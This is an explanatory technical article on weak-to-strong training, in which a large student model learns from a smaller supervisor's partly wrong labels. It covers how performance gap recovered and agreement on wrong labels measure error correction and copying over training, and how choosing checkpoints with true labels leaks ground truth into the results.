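# Error correction during weak-to-strong training and ground-truth leakage in early stopping

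## How a strong model is trained on weak labels and how correction is measured

Weak-to-strong training teaches a machine-learning model a task using answers from a less capable model. The less capable model is called the supervisor, and the more capable one is the student. Some of the supervisor's answers are wrong, and the student trains on all of them, yet it still tends to end up more accurate than the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) named this effect and measured it across a wide range of OpenAI's language models. The size of the effect is harder to determine because it depends on when training stops. A student can correct one of its supervisor's errors early in training and repeat that error later, and researchers have often chosen the stopping point using correct answers that a real supervisor would not have.

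### Why a small model stands in for people

The experiment is a small-scale version of a problem in AI safety. Developers steer language models largely through human judgement. People compare or rate outputs, and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This requires raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where no human could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Human supervisors would then be in roughly the position of a weak model supervising a strong one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also uses a weak model to stand in for human supervisors, and adds that at the current pace of improvement the problem may not stay theoretical for much longer.

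OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the original study, gives reasons to expect either that the student will copy the supervisor's errors or that it will correct them. The student is trained to match the supervisor's labels, so if it does this perfectly, it will reproduce the errors too. But a strong model has already been trained on a great deal of text and has most of the ability the task requires, so the labels may only need to indicate which task it is. If so, the supervisor only has to be right often enough to identify the task.

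Burns and colleagues give two reasons to expect this stand-in to make the results look too good. First, their strong models had no special practice at imitating small models, whereas a future model that has learned from human writing may be very good at predicting what humans would say, including their mistakes. Second, the strong models had probably met many of the test tasks during their original training, at least indirectly, for instance through simple science questions like those in one benchmark. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to draw out.

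### The experiment step by step

Burns and colleagues converted 22 public language benchmarks into two-class problems, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The classes are roughly equal in size, so guessing scores 50%.

The experimenter starts with a small pretrained model, which has learned general patterns from a large body of text but has not been trained on the task. The experimenter fine-tunes this model, which means training it further on examples of the task, using true labels (the correct answers). The resulting model is the supervisor. It then labels new inputs, and its predictions are the weak labels. The experimenter fine-tunes a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone to produce the student, and fine-tunes another copy of the large model on true labels. The accuracy of this second copy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well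 the large model can do the task when trained on correct labels.

Weak labels can be hard or soft. A hard label names one class, such as "correct". A soft label gives the supervisor's probability for each class, such as 60% correct and 40% incorrect. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language benchmarks and for a reward-modelling task, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. For chess puzzles, in which the model has to name the best move, they used hard labels, each naming the move to which the supervisor gave the highest probability.

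The supervisor's errors differ from typing mistakes in a data set. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that no random process corrupts labels that come from a model. The supervisor gets certain inputs wrong and would get them wrong again. Such errors can follow a pattern that the student can learn, and the student can then make the supervisor's mistakes on inputs that neither model has seen before.

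At each training step, the student predicts labels for one batch of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one step, so a single training run yields a series of candidate students. Hyperparameters are the values the experimenter sets, such as the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment).

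Early stopping is a way to choose among the checkpoints. In ordinary machine learning, the experimenter holds back some labelled examples, the validation set, and checks the model on them during training. Loss on the training examples usually keeps falling, but when loss on the validation examples starts to rise, the model has begun to memorise peculiarities of its training data. The experimenter then stops training or goes back to the best earlier checkpoint. A third set of examples, the test set, is used only to measure the final model.

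All of this assumes that the validation labels are correct. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor produces both the training and validation labels, so a student's validation score will improve as it gets better at predicting the supervisor's mistakes.

In the original study, Burns and colleagues stopped training differently across tasks. On the language benchmarks, they trained for two epochs in batches of 32 and stopped early based on accuracy against weak labels on a held-out validation set. They did not use early stopping for chess, where they trained for five epochs, or for reward modelling, where they trained for one epoch in batches of 220. Results on different tasks therefore come from different points in a student's training.

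### Which labels belong in which data set

A faithful simulation gives the student's trainer only what a real supervisor would have. Whether a simulation does this depends on four datasets and the labels attached to each.

| Data set | Purpose | Labels it may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training | Fine-tune the small model | True labels |
| Student training | Fine-tune the large model | Weak labels only |
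| Validation | Choose a checkpoint and hyperparameters | Weak labels only |
| Test | Measure the finished models | True labels for scoring, weak labels for measuring agreement |

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the experiment with this setup, using openly available models. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with eight billion, and the researchers used the smaller model's predictions on a validation set to decide when to stop training the larger one early.

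The supervisor and the student need separate training sets. Models do better on examples they have trained on, so the supervisor's labels for its own training examples would be unnaturally accurate. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language benchmark in half. They kept related items, such as several proposed answers to one question, in the same half so that the supervisor would not label near-copies of its own training examples.

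The true labels used to train the supervisor can't legitimately be used to check the student as well. In the analogy, they stand for whatever made the human supervisors as competent as they are, and that competence doesn't give them the correct answers to questions they can't solve. The ceiling model also trains on true labels, which is harmless as long as it is used only for comparison and nothing about its training influences choices about the student.

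The order in which data are split and weakly labelled matters. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives a clean example from a neighbouring problem, making predicted probabilities reliable within many overlapping groups. It split a fully labelled data set first, then generated weak labels separately within each part. The learning method and the validation criterion received only the weak labels, and the true labels were used for reporting and analysis. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents devise the training methods and removed all training and test labels from the agents' workspace, but the agents still received a score for each set of predictions they submitted.

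Ground-truth leakage occurs when true labels help to choose a checkpoint, a setting or a method, but the result is presented as the product of weak labels alone. This can happen even if the student never trains on true labels.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for a weak-to-strong experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

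PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. It can fall outside this range. For example, a student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

Burns and colleagues tested this in image recognition, using AlexNet, an old and fairly weak network that labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger models separately. They trained only a simple classifier on top of each strong model and left the rest of it fixed. The smaller model reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The larger reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. The larger model was more accurate but had a lower PGR because the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its ceiling was wider.

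Dividing by the gap between supervisor and ceiling also magnifies differences in accuracy, especially when the gap is small. If supervisor and ceiling are 20 percentage points apart, a two-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 10 points. If they are four points apart, the same change in accuracy changes PGR by 50 points. Chance variation on the test set is magnified by the same factor. EleutherAI left four data sets out of its comparisons because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them, leaving almost no gap to recover. It also computed PGR from the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, so its figures are not directly comparable with PGRs computed from accuracy.

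### Agreement, and what it conceals

PGR measures the student's overall gain but not where that gain came from. Finding the source requires measuring agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer, separately for the inputs the supervisor gets right and those it gets wrong.

Write w for the supervisor's accuracy. Let a_c be the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor where the weak label is correct, and a_w its rate of agreement where the weak label is wrong. A low a_w means that the student corrects many errors, and a high a_w means that it copies them. On a two-class task the student can be right in just two ways. It can agree with a correct label, which happens on a share w·a_c of all inputs, or it can disagree with a wrong one, since the only other answer is then the true one. That gives

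accuracy = w·a_c + (1 − w)(1 − a_w)

The student agrees with the supervisor either on a correct label or on a wrong one, so

agreement = w·a_c + (1 − w)·a_w

The same decomposition appears, in terms of error rates, in work on speech recognition at Amazon that predates the OpenAI study. Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Large-scale Teacher-Student Training for On-device Acoustic Models*, used it to explain why their larger students sometimes beat their teachers. The student comes out ahead when its corrections outnumber the new mistakes it makes by rejecting good labels:

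(1 − w)(1 − a_w) > w(1 − a_c)

To become more accurate than a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, the student has to reject wrong labels at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it rejects correct ones. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the factor is 9, because there are fewer wrong labels to correct and more correct ones that the student could wrongly reject.

Subtracting accuracy from agreement removes the shared term:

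agreement − accuracy = (1 − w)(2a_w − 1)

If the supervisor makes any errors, agreement exceeds accuracy exactly when a_w is above one half, meaning the student copies more of the supervisor's errors than it corrects. When a study does not report a_w, readers can use this equation to calculate it from the overall figures for w, accuracy and agreement.

If the student always agrees with the supervisor, a_c and a_w both equal 1, so the student's accuracy equals w, the supervisor's accuracy, and PGR is zero. PGR is also zero when a student's corrections and new mistakes cancel out, so a PGR of zero does not imply full agreement. EleutherAI notes that perfect imitation differs from memorising individual training examples, because PGR is measured on separate test inputs. A student can copy the supervisor's errors on those inputs without having memorised any training examples.

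With more than two classes, a student model can disagree with a wrong label and still be wrong. In chess, for example, it can reject the supervisor's bad move and choose another bad move. The formula for accuracy then gives only an upper limit, and low agreement with wrong labels is weaker evidence of correction than it is with two classes.

A hypothetical example with two checkpoints from one run shows why the split matters. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.90.

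| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correct labels (a_c) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Agreement on wrong labels (a_w) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Overall agreement | 0.845 | 0.919 |
| Student accuracy | 0.785 | 0.739 |
| PGR | 0.425 | 0.195 |

The later student fits the supervisor better in both respects but performs worse. Someone with only weak labels would keep the later checkpoint, because overall agreement is the only row they can compute. With true labels, they would keep the earlier checkpoint and report more than twice the PGR from the same training run.

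Whether real students behave like this invented one depends on how fast a_w rises during training and whether it rises before or after a_c. If a_w rises late in a run, the stopping point matters a good deal, and so does who is allowed to choose it and which labels they use.

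## How agreement with wrong labels rises during training

Machine-learning researchers use "memorisation" for two processes, and a student in weak-to-strong training can undergo both. It can store individual training examples with their labels, right or wrong, which may barely change its answers to new questions. It can also learn which kinds of input the supervisor gets wrong, and then make the supervisor's mistakes on inputs outside the training set. This raises a_w, the student's rate of agreement with wrong labels on test inputs, and so undoes its corrections.

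### Stored examples and learned error patterns

A supervisor that judges proposed answers to science questions might tend to accept any answer that repeats words from the question, so its wrong labels would have a common cause. A large student could still memorise the wrong label for each training question, and it would then have to rely on its knowledge of science for new questions. But it could instead learn to accept answers that repeat the question's words, and it would then accept wrong answers to questions that neither model had seen.

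*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses a small theoretical model to show that memorising wrong labels can be harmless. Its image-like inputs have three patches, two with signals related to the class and one with random noise. Some signals are easy to learn and others are hard. The supervisor, a linear network, does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals, while the student, a two-layer network, has the capacity to classify every input correctly. The student can lower its training loss by learning the signals or by memorising the noise patch, which identifies each example. When training data are scarce but above a certain size, the student can fit the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and still classify new inputs almost perfectly. Below that size, the same kind of fitting harms its accuracy on new inputs.

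The two processes also run at different speeds. A network usually needs several passes over an example to store an arbitrary label, but it can learn an error pattern without seeing any example twice, because the pattern recurs across examples. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a batch of 32 contains about ten wrong labels, and those that share a cause push the student's weights in the same direction. After 200 batches with no repeats, the student has trained on 6,400 inputs, roughly 1,900 of them with wrong labels. For this reason, Burns and colleagues expected that a student might overfit to its supervisor in less than one epoch.

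The standard way to reduce memorization of individual labels is to use more data, since the network then trains on each example fewer times. But more data also makes it easier for the network to learn the supervisor's systematic errors, because each extra weak label is further evidence of how the supervisor behaves. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation of the supervisor.

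An experimenter who holds true labels for analysis can tell the processes apart by measuring agreement in several places:

| Measurement | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong labels on training inputs already used, minus the same rate on held-out inputs | Stored examples |
| Agreement with wrong labels on held-out inputs | A learned error pattern |
| Agreement with wrong labels on each new batch of the first epoch, before the weights change | A learned error pattern |
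| Agreement with correct labels on held-out inputs | General damage to the student |

The measurement on new batches works because every batch in the first epoch is new to the student, so its predictions just before each weight update are held-out predictions. The experimenter can record them during training without a separate evaluation. From the second epoch onwards, the student has already trained on the inputs, so the recorded agreement reflects both memorized labels and learned patterns.

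Agreement with correct labels (a_c) belongs in the table because agreement with wrong labels (a_w) can rise without any copying. On a two-class task, a student that becomes erratic drifts towards agreeing with half of all labels, right or wrong. Its a_w might rise from 0.3 to 0.4, but its a_c would drop at the same time. A rise in a_w while a_c holds steady or improves is much better evidence of copying.

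Earlier research on noisy labels, before weak-to-strong training, mostly concerned memorization. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit and colleagues trained image classifiers on data that included random labels. The networks first learned patterns common to many examples, and their accuracy on clean validation data peaked before they had fitted the random labels. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Tänzer, Ruder and Rei found a slower progression in BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. They randomly altered labels in a task that involves finding names in text. BERT improved quickly during the first epoch, then its training and validation scores barely changed. Only after several epochs did it begin to fit the altered labels, and its validation score then fell.

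Random changes to the labels follow no pattern, so BERT could fit them only by memorizing them, and the plateau left plenty of time to stop training. Results with real supervisors suggest that this period can be much shorter when the errors come from another model.

### Accuracy that peaks within one epoch

The clearest curves come from the reward-modelling task of Burns and colleagues, who trained the student for a single epoch and tracked its test accuracy against true labels. When the student was only somewhat larger than the supervisor, accuracy typically rose from start to finish. With a much larger student, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the epoch. Repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain this fall, because the student saw each comparison only once.

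The language benchmarks showed the same pattern over two epochs. Memorization of the labels may contribute there, since the second epoch repeats earlier inputs. On these benchmarks, PGR fell by about 15 percentage points from the best checkpoint to the last. Burns and colleagues describe the shape of the curves but don't give a typical step for the peak, so their results don't provide a rule such as "stop after a third of an epoch".

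The chess runs were the longest, at about 7,800 steps, but Burns and colleagues published no accuracy curves for them. They compared students with the same models before fine-tuning, which could already solve some puzzles because their pretraining data included chess games. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than they were before fine-tuning. Training on weak labels can therefore make a model worse at a task it could already partly do, but we can't tell from this comparison whether accuracy rose first.

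The same study also found that, for a given supervisor, larger students finished training with lower agreement on wrong labels than smaller students did, even though accuracy peaks and then falls where the gap between student and supervisor is large. These findings can both hold if larger students start with many more corrections. A much stronger student can then lose a large share of its corrections and still finish with more than a student barely stronger than its supervisor, which corrects few errors at any stage and so has few corrections to lose.

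Burns and colleagues saw no significant improvement from the usual defences against overfitting. They tried stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and low-rank adaptation, which restricts how far fine-tuning can change each layer. These results would be expected if the problem is a simple pattern that even a restricted student can learn. But the evidence is weak, because the experiments were preliminary and the researchers did not tune each method thoroughly.

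### What rising agreement does to accuracy

In the earlier two-checkpoint example, the student already copied most of the supervisor's errors at the first checkpoint. A student that starts by correcting most of them can lose more accuracy if it later learns to copy them. In another example with the same supervisor and ceiling, the supervisor labels 700 of 1,000 two-class test questions correctly. At an early checkpoint, the student agrees with 95% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. At a later checkpoint, it agrees with 97% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones.

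| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels the student accepts | 665 | 679 |
| Correct labels it rejects (new mistakes) | 35 | 21 |
| Wrong labels it rejects (corrections) | 180 | 90 |
| Wrong labels it accepts (copied errors) | 120 | 210 |
| Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.769 |
| Agreement | 0.785 | 0.889 |
| PGR | 0.725 | 0.345 |

Between the checkpoints, the student fixes 14 of its own mistakes but loses 90 of its corrections to the supervisor's labels, for a net loss of 76 correct answers. Its agreement with the supervisor rises by more than ten points. Accuracy starts above agreement and ends below it, which on a two-class task means that a_w, the rate of agreement with wrong labels, has risen above one half.

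The early checkpoint in this example is good compared with real results. Burns and colleagues found that the student's agreement with its supervisor was consistently high under ordinary fine-tuning, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. They report agreement below student accuracy in a few settings where they added a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak label.

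The arithmetic also explains why a peak is likely once a_w starts to climb. Accuracy rises as long as the student gains more from accepting correct labels than it loses from accepting wrong ones:

w × (increase in a_c) > (1 − w) × (increase in a_w)

With a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, accuracy falls when the student's agreement with wrong labels (a_w) grows more than 2.3 times as fast as its agreement with correct ones (a_c). Early in training, both rates can rise a lot. Once a_c reaches 0.95, accepting every correct label would add only 35 right answers per 1,000, while the student could still lose 180 corrections.

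Accuracy can fall because a_c falls or because a_w rises, so the published accuracy curves alone don't establish copying. A comparison from the language benchmarks provides some of the missing evidence. Burns and colleagues kept two checkpoints from each run, one with the best accuracy on true labels and one with the best agreement with held-out weak labels. The second checkpoint had a PGR about 10 points lower. Its agreement is higher and its accuracy is lower, so agreement minus accuracy, which equals (1 − w)(2a_w − 1), is larger. So a_w must be higher too, apart from chance differences between the validation and test sets.

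The size of the rise is harder to determine. Suppose again that the supervisor's accuracy is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.90. Losing 10 PGR points then means losing two percentage points of accuracy, so a_w must rise by at least 3.3 percentage points. The actual rise is larger, depending on how much overall agreement rose between the checkpoints. The 10-point figure also comes from comparing medians over many pairs of models and tasks, so some runs may not have behaved this way.

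### Whether the correct answer survives

A student that has begun to copy an error from its supervisor may have lost the information needed for the right answer, or it may still have that information but output the supervisor's answer. If the student still has the information, a small change to the output might recover the right answer; otherwise, it would need new training.

Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as its input. The experimenter freezes the network and trains only the probe, so its accuracy indicates how easily one can read the answer from what the network already computes. They probed the last layer of activations before the output, on a subset of the language benchmarks, and averaged the results:

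| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on the base model with true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tune the model on weak labels, then train a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tune the whole model on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning the student on partly wrong labels made the correct answer easier for a linear probe to read from its activations. This closed 60% of the performance gap between a probe on the base model and full fine-tuning on true labels. The probe also noticeably outperformed the student's own output, so the activations contained usable information about the correct answer that the output did not reflect. Burns and colleagues connect this with work by Kirichenko and colleagues on spurious cues, such as a background that usually appears with a certain object. Models trained on biased data gave biased answers, but a linear probe could still read the intended category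 from their activations.

This favours the view that weak training hides correct answers more than it destroys them, but the experiment doesn't settle what happens late in training. It compares a base model with a fine-tuned one and doesn't follow the probe from checkpoint to checkpoint. Readability may peak and then decline, and a probe at the end would miss that. The result is also averaged over all test inputs, so a six-point gain could come mainly from questions that the supervisor got right, where there was no supervisor error to imitate.

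The remaining four-point gap, between 78% and 82%, is also ambiguous. Weak training may have erased some information, or the network may still hold it in a form that a linear classifier can't extract. The probe also learned part of the task directly from true labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

A sharper test would be to train a new probe at every checkpoint, using true labels from a separate set of questions, and score it only on test inputs that the supervisor got wrong. If the student's own accuracy on those inputs fell and the probe's did not, the student would still represent the correct answer late in training but output it less often. A fall in both would suggest that the student no longer represented the answer, though it could also mean that the student represented it in a form the probe can't detect.

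### Final scores from openly available models

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor error correction in mathematics to overfitting on wrong labels. The supervisors were small chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Deepseek 7B Chat, and the students were base models from the same two families, with 70 and 67 billion parameters. Each weak label was a full worked solution. The students trained on either 7,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or 6,000 from the harder MATH set. Each run lasted two epochs with a batch size of 128, or roughly 100 steps.

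They then tried to remove wrong labels without using the true ones. They sampled ten solutions per problem from the supervisor and kept a problem only if enough of them had the same final answer.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Best PGR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7% | 99% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 36% | 113% |
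| GSM8K, Deepseek 67B | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 51% | 83% |
| MATH, Deepseek 67B | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 66% | 120% |

The striking result in the first row depends on a gain of 0.4 points, which is about five of the 1,319 test problems and well within the sampling error of the scores. The last column also favors filtering, because it reports the best of seven or eight thresholds by test score. Even so, most thresholds on GSM8K beat unfiltered training by several points of accuracy for both students, so the benefit there doesn't depend on picking the best threshold.

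Filtering shows that wrong labels did damage but not when, because a student that copied errors from the first step could finish with the same score as one that corrected them for 50 steps before copying them. The filter also changed more than label accuracy. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold on MATH, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and at the strictest setting the Llama student did worse than its supervisor. PGRs above 100% are a separate concern, since they mean that fine-tuning on true labels did not bring out these students' best performance.

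Low agreement on wrong labels would be weak evidence of correction here, because the answers are open-ended, as in chess. Shi and colleagues found that the form of the label also matters. When they replaced worked solutions on GSM8K with final answers alone, the student scored 13.6%, compared with its supervisor's 14.6%.

An additional experiment on SciQ, a benchmark of science questions, used the original two-class procedure, which allows a firmer calculation. A supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters scored 83.8%, and students with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 87.3% and 88.6%. The smaller student's net gain was 3.5 points, so it must have corrected at least 3.5 of the supervisor's 16.2 points of error. Its a_w was therefore at most 0.78, and the same reasoning gives at most 0.70 for the larger student. Both students still corrected some of the supervisor's errors at the end of training,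 though they may have lost other corrections along the way. Filtering raised their PGRs by only 6 and 8 points.

EleutherAI approached the problem by having a trained student relabel its own training set and then training a fresh copy of the large model on the new labels. This limits the harm from copying, because a second student that reproduced its new labels perfectly would do no worse than the first. Two rounds of relabeling did not consistently improve results across its data sets. Late copying may have done these students little harm, since EleutherAI had already used weak labels to stop their training early. The new labels would also contain every error that the first student had copied, and the second student could learn those errors.

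### The shortage of step-by-step measurements

Few studies plot agreement with wrong labels by training step. Burns and colleagues plotted accuracy by step, but plotted agreement with wrong labels by student size. When they added random noise to the weak labels, students matched those labels less well, especially early in training, but did not perform better in the end. Shi and colleagues compared final scores. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which combines theory with language-model experiments, advises against training too much on weak labels.

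In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 471 saved versions of two open language models from different stages of pretraining and trained each on weak labels for reward modelling. Early versions failed to beat the supervisor and later ones succeeded, so correction depends heavily on what the student has learned beforehand. But they trained every student for a single epoch, to limit overfitting, and plotted accuracy against the amount of pretraining, so the plots don't show how copying of wrong labels changes during fine-tuning.

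Their synthetic experiment does follow a training run for 2,000 steps. The supervisor and student are both simple models, each defined by a direction in space, and pretraining determines how close the student's starting direction is to the true one. A student that started close quickly reached a lower error than its supervisor, but its error then levelled off and slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's. A student that started far away never did better than the supervisor. The mathematical analysis assumes a fresh example at every step, which rules out memorization, but it guarantees only the improvement and the levelling-off, so the evidence for the later drift comes from the simulation.

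Oh and colleagues observed a similar reversal in their small networks when training data were plentiful. Early in training, the student reached almost zero test error while still disagreeing with a substantial share of its training labels. When they kept training until the loss on the weak labels reached zero, test error rose to nearly the supervisor's level. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives two time scales for another simple kind of network, in which the student learns the supervisor's errors on the slower one.

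These synthetic runs measure error, but a student can match its supervisor's error rate while making different mistakes. The missing curves for language models would take little extra work to produce. An experimenter who already evaluates checkpoints against true labels only needs to save the supervisor's predictions on the same test inputs and report a_c and a_w separately at each step.

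## How the type of error and the size of the student change what is copied

Two equally accurate sets of weak labels can train very different students, because random errors contain no pattern for the student to learn. In an appendix to their study, Burns and colleagues held the weak labels' accuracy fixed and changed which labels were wrong.

### Errors that a student can or cannot predict

The simplest version of the experiment used linear probes instead of whole language models. Questions from SciQ, a science benchmark, were run through a mid-sized model, whose activations represented each question as a long list of numbers. The supervisor probes could use only the first few hundred of these numbers, while the student probes could use more. A student can therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers no weight. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and then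 gave hard labels to another 13,000 for the student.

| Source of the weak labels | Result |
|---|---|
| A probe with fewer features than the student | Student barely better than its supervisor, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| True labels, with random ones flipped to give the same accuracy | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| A probe with 300 features, with random flips added | Student about as accurate as the 300-feature probe before the flips |

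Even when imitation was this easy, agreement did not reach 100%, probably because the student had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

In the mixed case, the student removed the random noise and kept the probe's own errors. Suppose the 300-feature probe is right 80% of the time and the experimenter flips 20% of its labels. The labels are then right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A student that recovers the original probe scores 80% without correcting any of the probe's mistakes. With a ceiling of 90%, its PGR measured against the noisy labels is a substantial 55%, all of it from undoing the random flips.

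A short calculation shows why the location of the errors matters so much. With enough training on weak labels, a student gives the most common label among inputs that it treats alike. A mistake therefore survives only where the supervisor is wrong more than half the time. Here are three invented supervisors for a two-class task, all right 70% of the time:

| Where the supervisor errs | Accuracy of a student that has fully learned the labels |
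|---|---|
| On 30% of every kind of question | 100% |
| On all questions of one recognisable kind, which make up 30% of the total | 70% |
| On 60% of the questions in one recognisable half, and on none in the other half | 50% |

In the last row, the student ends up worse than its supervisor because it always makes a mistake that the supervisor makes often. These outcomes assume unlimited data. A real student starts with knowledge of its own and usually stops training well before it has learned everything it could from the labels.

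It also matters which inputs the supervisor labels correctly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) sorts inputs by the patterns they contain. Both the supervisor and the student can use an easy pattern, but only the student can use a hard one. When an input contains both, the supervisor usually labels it correctly by using the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from those labels. The student can then apply what it has learned to inputs that contain only the hard pattern, on which the supervisor is unreliable. In a synthetic experiment, students struggled to learn the hard pattern when very few inputs contained both, and accuracy rose towards the ceiling as the share of such inputs grew.

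### Equal error rates, different training curves

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned full language models on artificial errors. For each data set, they flipped enough of the true labels to match a real supervisor's error rate. In one version they flipped the labels of random examples. In others they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the inputs on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the inputs that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

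PGR varied widely across these equally accurate label sets. The researchers also tracked the student's agreement with the labels during training on three data sets, and the curves differed by type of error. With labels from a real weak model, the student often generalised well at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, it learned them much sooner. Length is easy to detect, so the student only had to learn to give the opposite answer on long prompts. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training and hardly learned the errors.

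A stopping point that suits one supervisor may therefore come too late for another with the same accuracy. Experiments with random flips are also a poor guide to weak-to-strong training. Random flips leave a long safe period, as in the work on BERT and altered name labels, and a method that relies on this period may fail when the errors have a common cause. Burns and colleagues call random noise a trivial way to get good generalisation, and very unlike the human errors they ultimately care about.

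The curves show overall agreement without separating correct labels from wrong ones, and the study gives no step counts for "much sooner". Overall agreement is also hard to compare across error types. If 30% of the labels are randomly flipped, a student that answers every question correctly will agree with only 70% of them, so a flat agreement curve at 70% could be a perfect result.

### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

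In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels just by repeating one word.

| Training method | Average PGR with the answer in the prompt | Average PGR on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.002 | About 0.2 |
| With the confidence loss | 0.046 | About 0.8 |

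The large model had the same prior knowledge in both settings, and the supervisor's labels were no less accurate. The main change was how easily the student could infer those labels, and that was enough to remove nearly all of its correction of the supervisor's errors. I would not read much into the small advantage of the confidence loss, since its average had a spread of 0.108, though it produced real gains on several tasks.

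The collapse in performance with the confidence loss is perhaps the more worrying result. The loss's weight rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so if a student learns to repeat the supervisor's answer within that period, the loss would then reward it for confidence in copied answers. This would explain why the method works well when copying is slow and badly when copying is immediate, but Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation.

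The test prompts also included the supervisor's verdict, which makes the setup artificial in an important way. A deployed student would have to infer that verdict. The experiment shows what happens when no inference is needed, and real students will fall somewhere between this case and the random flips.

### Errors that the two models already share

A student may already make some of its supervisor's mistakes before fine-tuning. Agreement on wrong labels (a_w) counts these as well as the mistakes the student copies during fine-tuning. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap before fine-tuning and asked whether it predicts how much the student gains.

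Raw overlap is misleading because two accurate models agree a lot by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of inputs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For two-class tasks with hard answers, their similarity score is

similarity = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

Zero means the models overlap no more than independent models would, and 1 means they make all the same mistakes. The full version also uses the models' probabilities, so answers of 49% and 51% count as nearly identical.

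Goel and colleagues trained 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 of the original language tasks, with supervisors of one to three billion parameters and students of seven to nine billion. Students gained more from training when they had been less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation arises because a student that starts far below its supervisor has more to gain and also tends to differ more from it. After controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but explains only about 12% of the remaining variation. The study is correlational, and they note that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

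In their breakdown of the test inputs, the trained students were right on 71.9% of those where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model, the same large model trained on true labels, was right. On two-class tasks, this means the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. These students were trained with a confidence loss, so students trained with plain fine-tuning may copy more of these errors.

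Students also learned things from their supervisors that training on true labels had not brought out. They scored 42.2% on examples where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong. A method that suppressed all imitation would remove these gains as well as the copied errors.

Error overlap may become a bigger problem as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two hard question sets, grouping them by accuracy and comparing each model only with models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes than their accuracy would produce by chance. If a supervisor and student share a mistake from the start, no stopping point can recover a correction that the student never made. Measuring a_w before the first weight update would separate these shared errors from those that fine-tuning adds.

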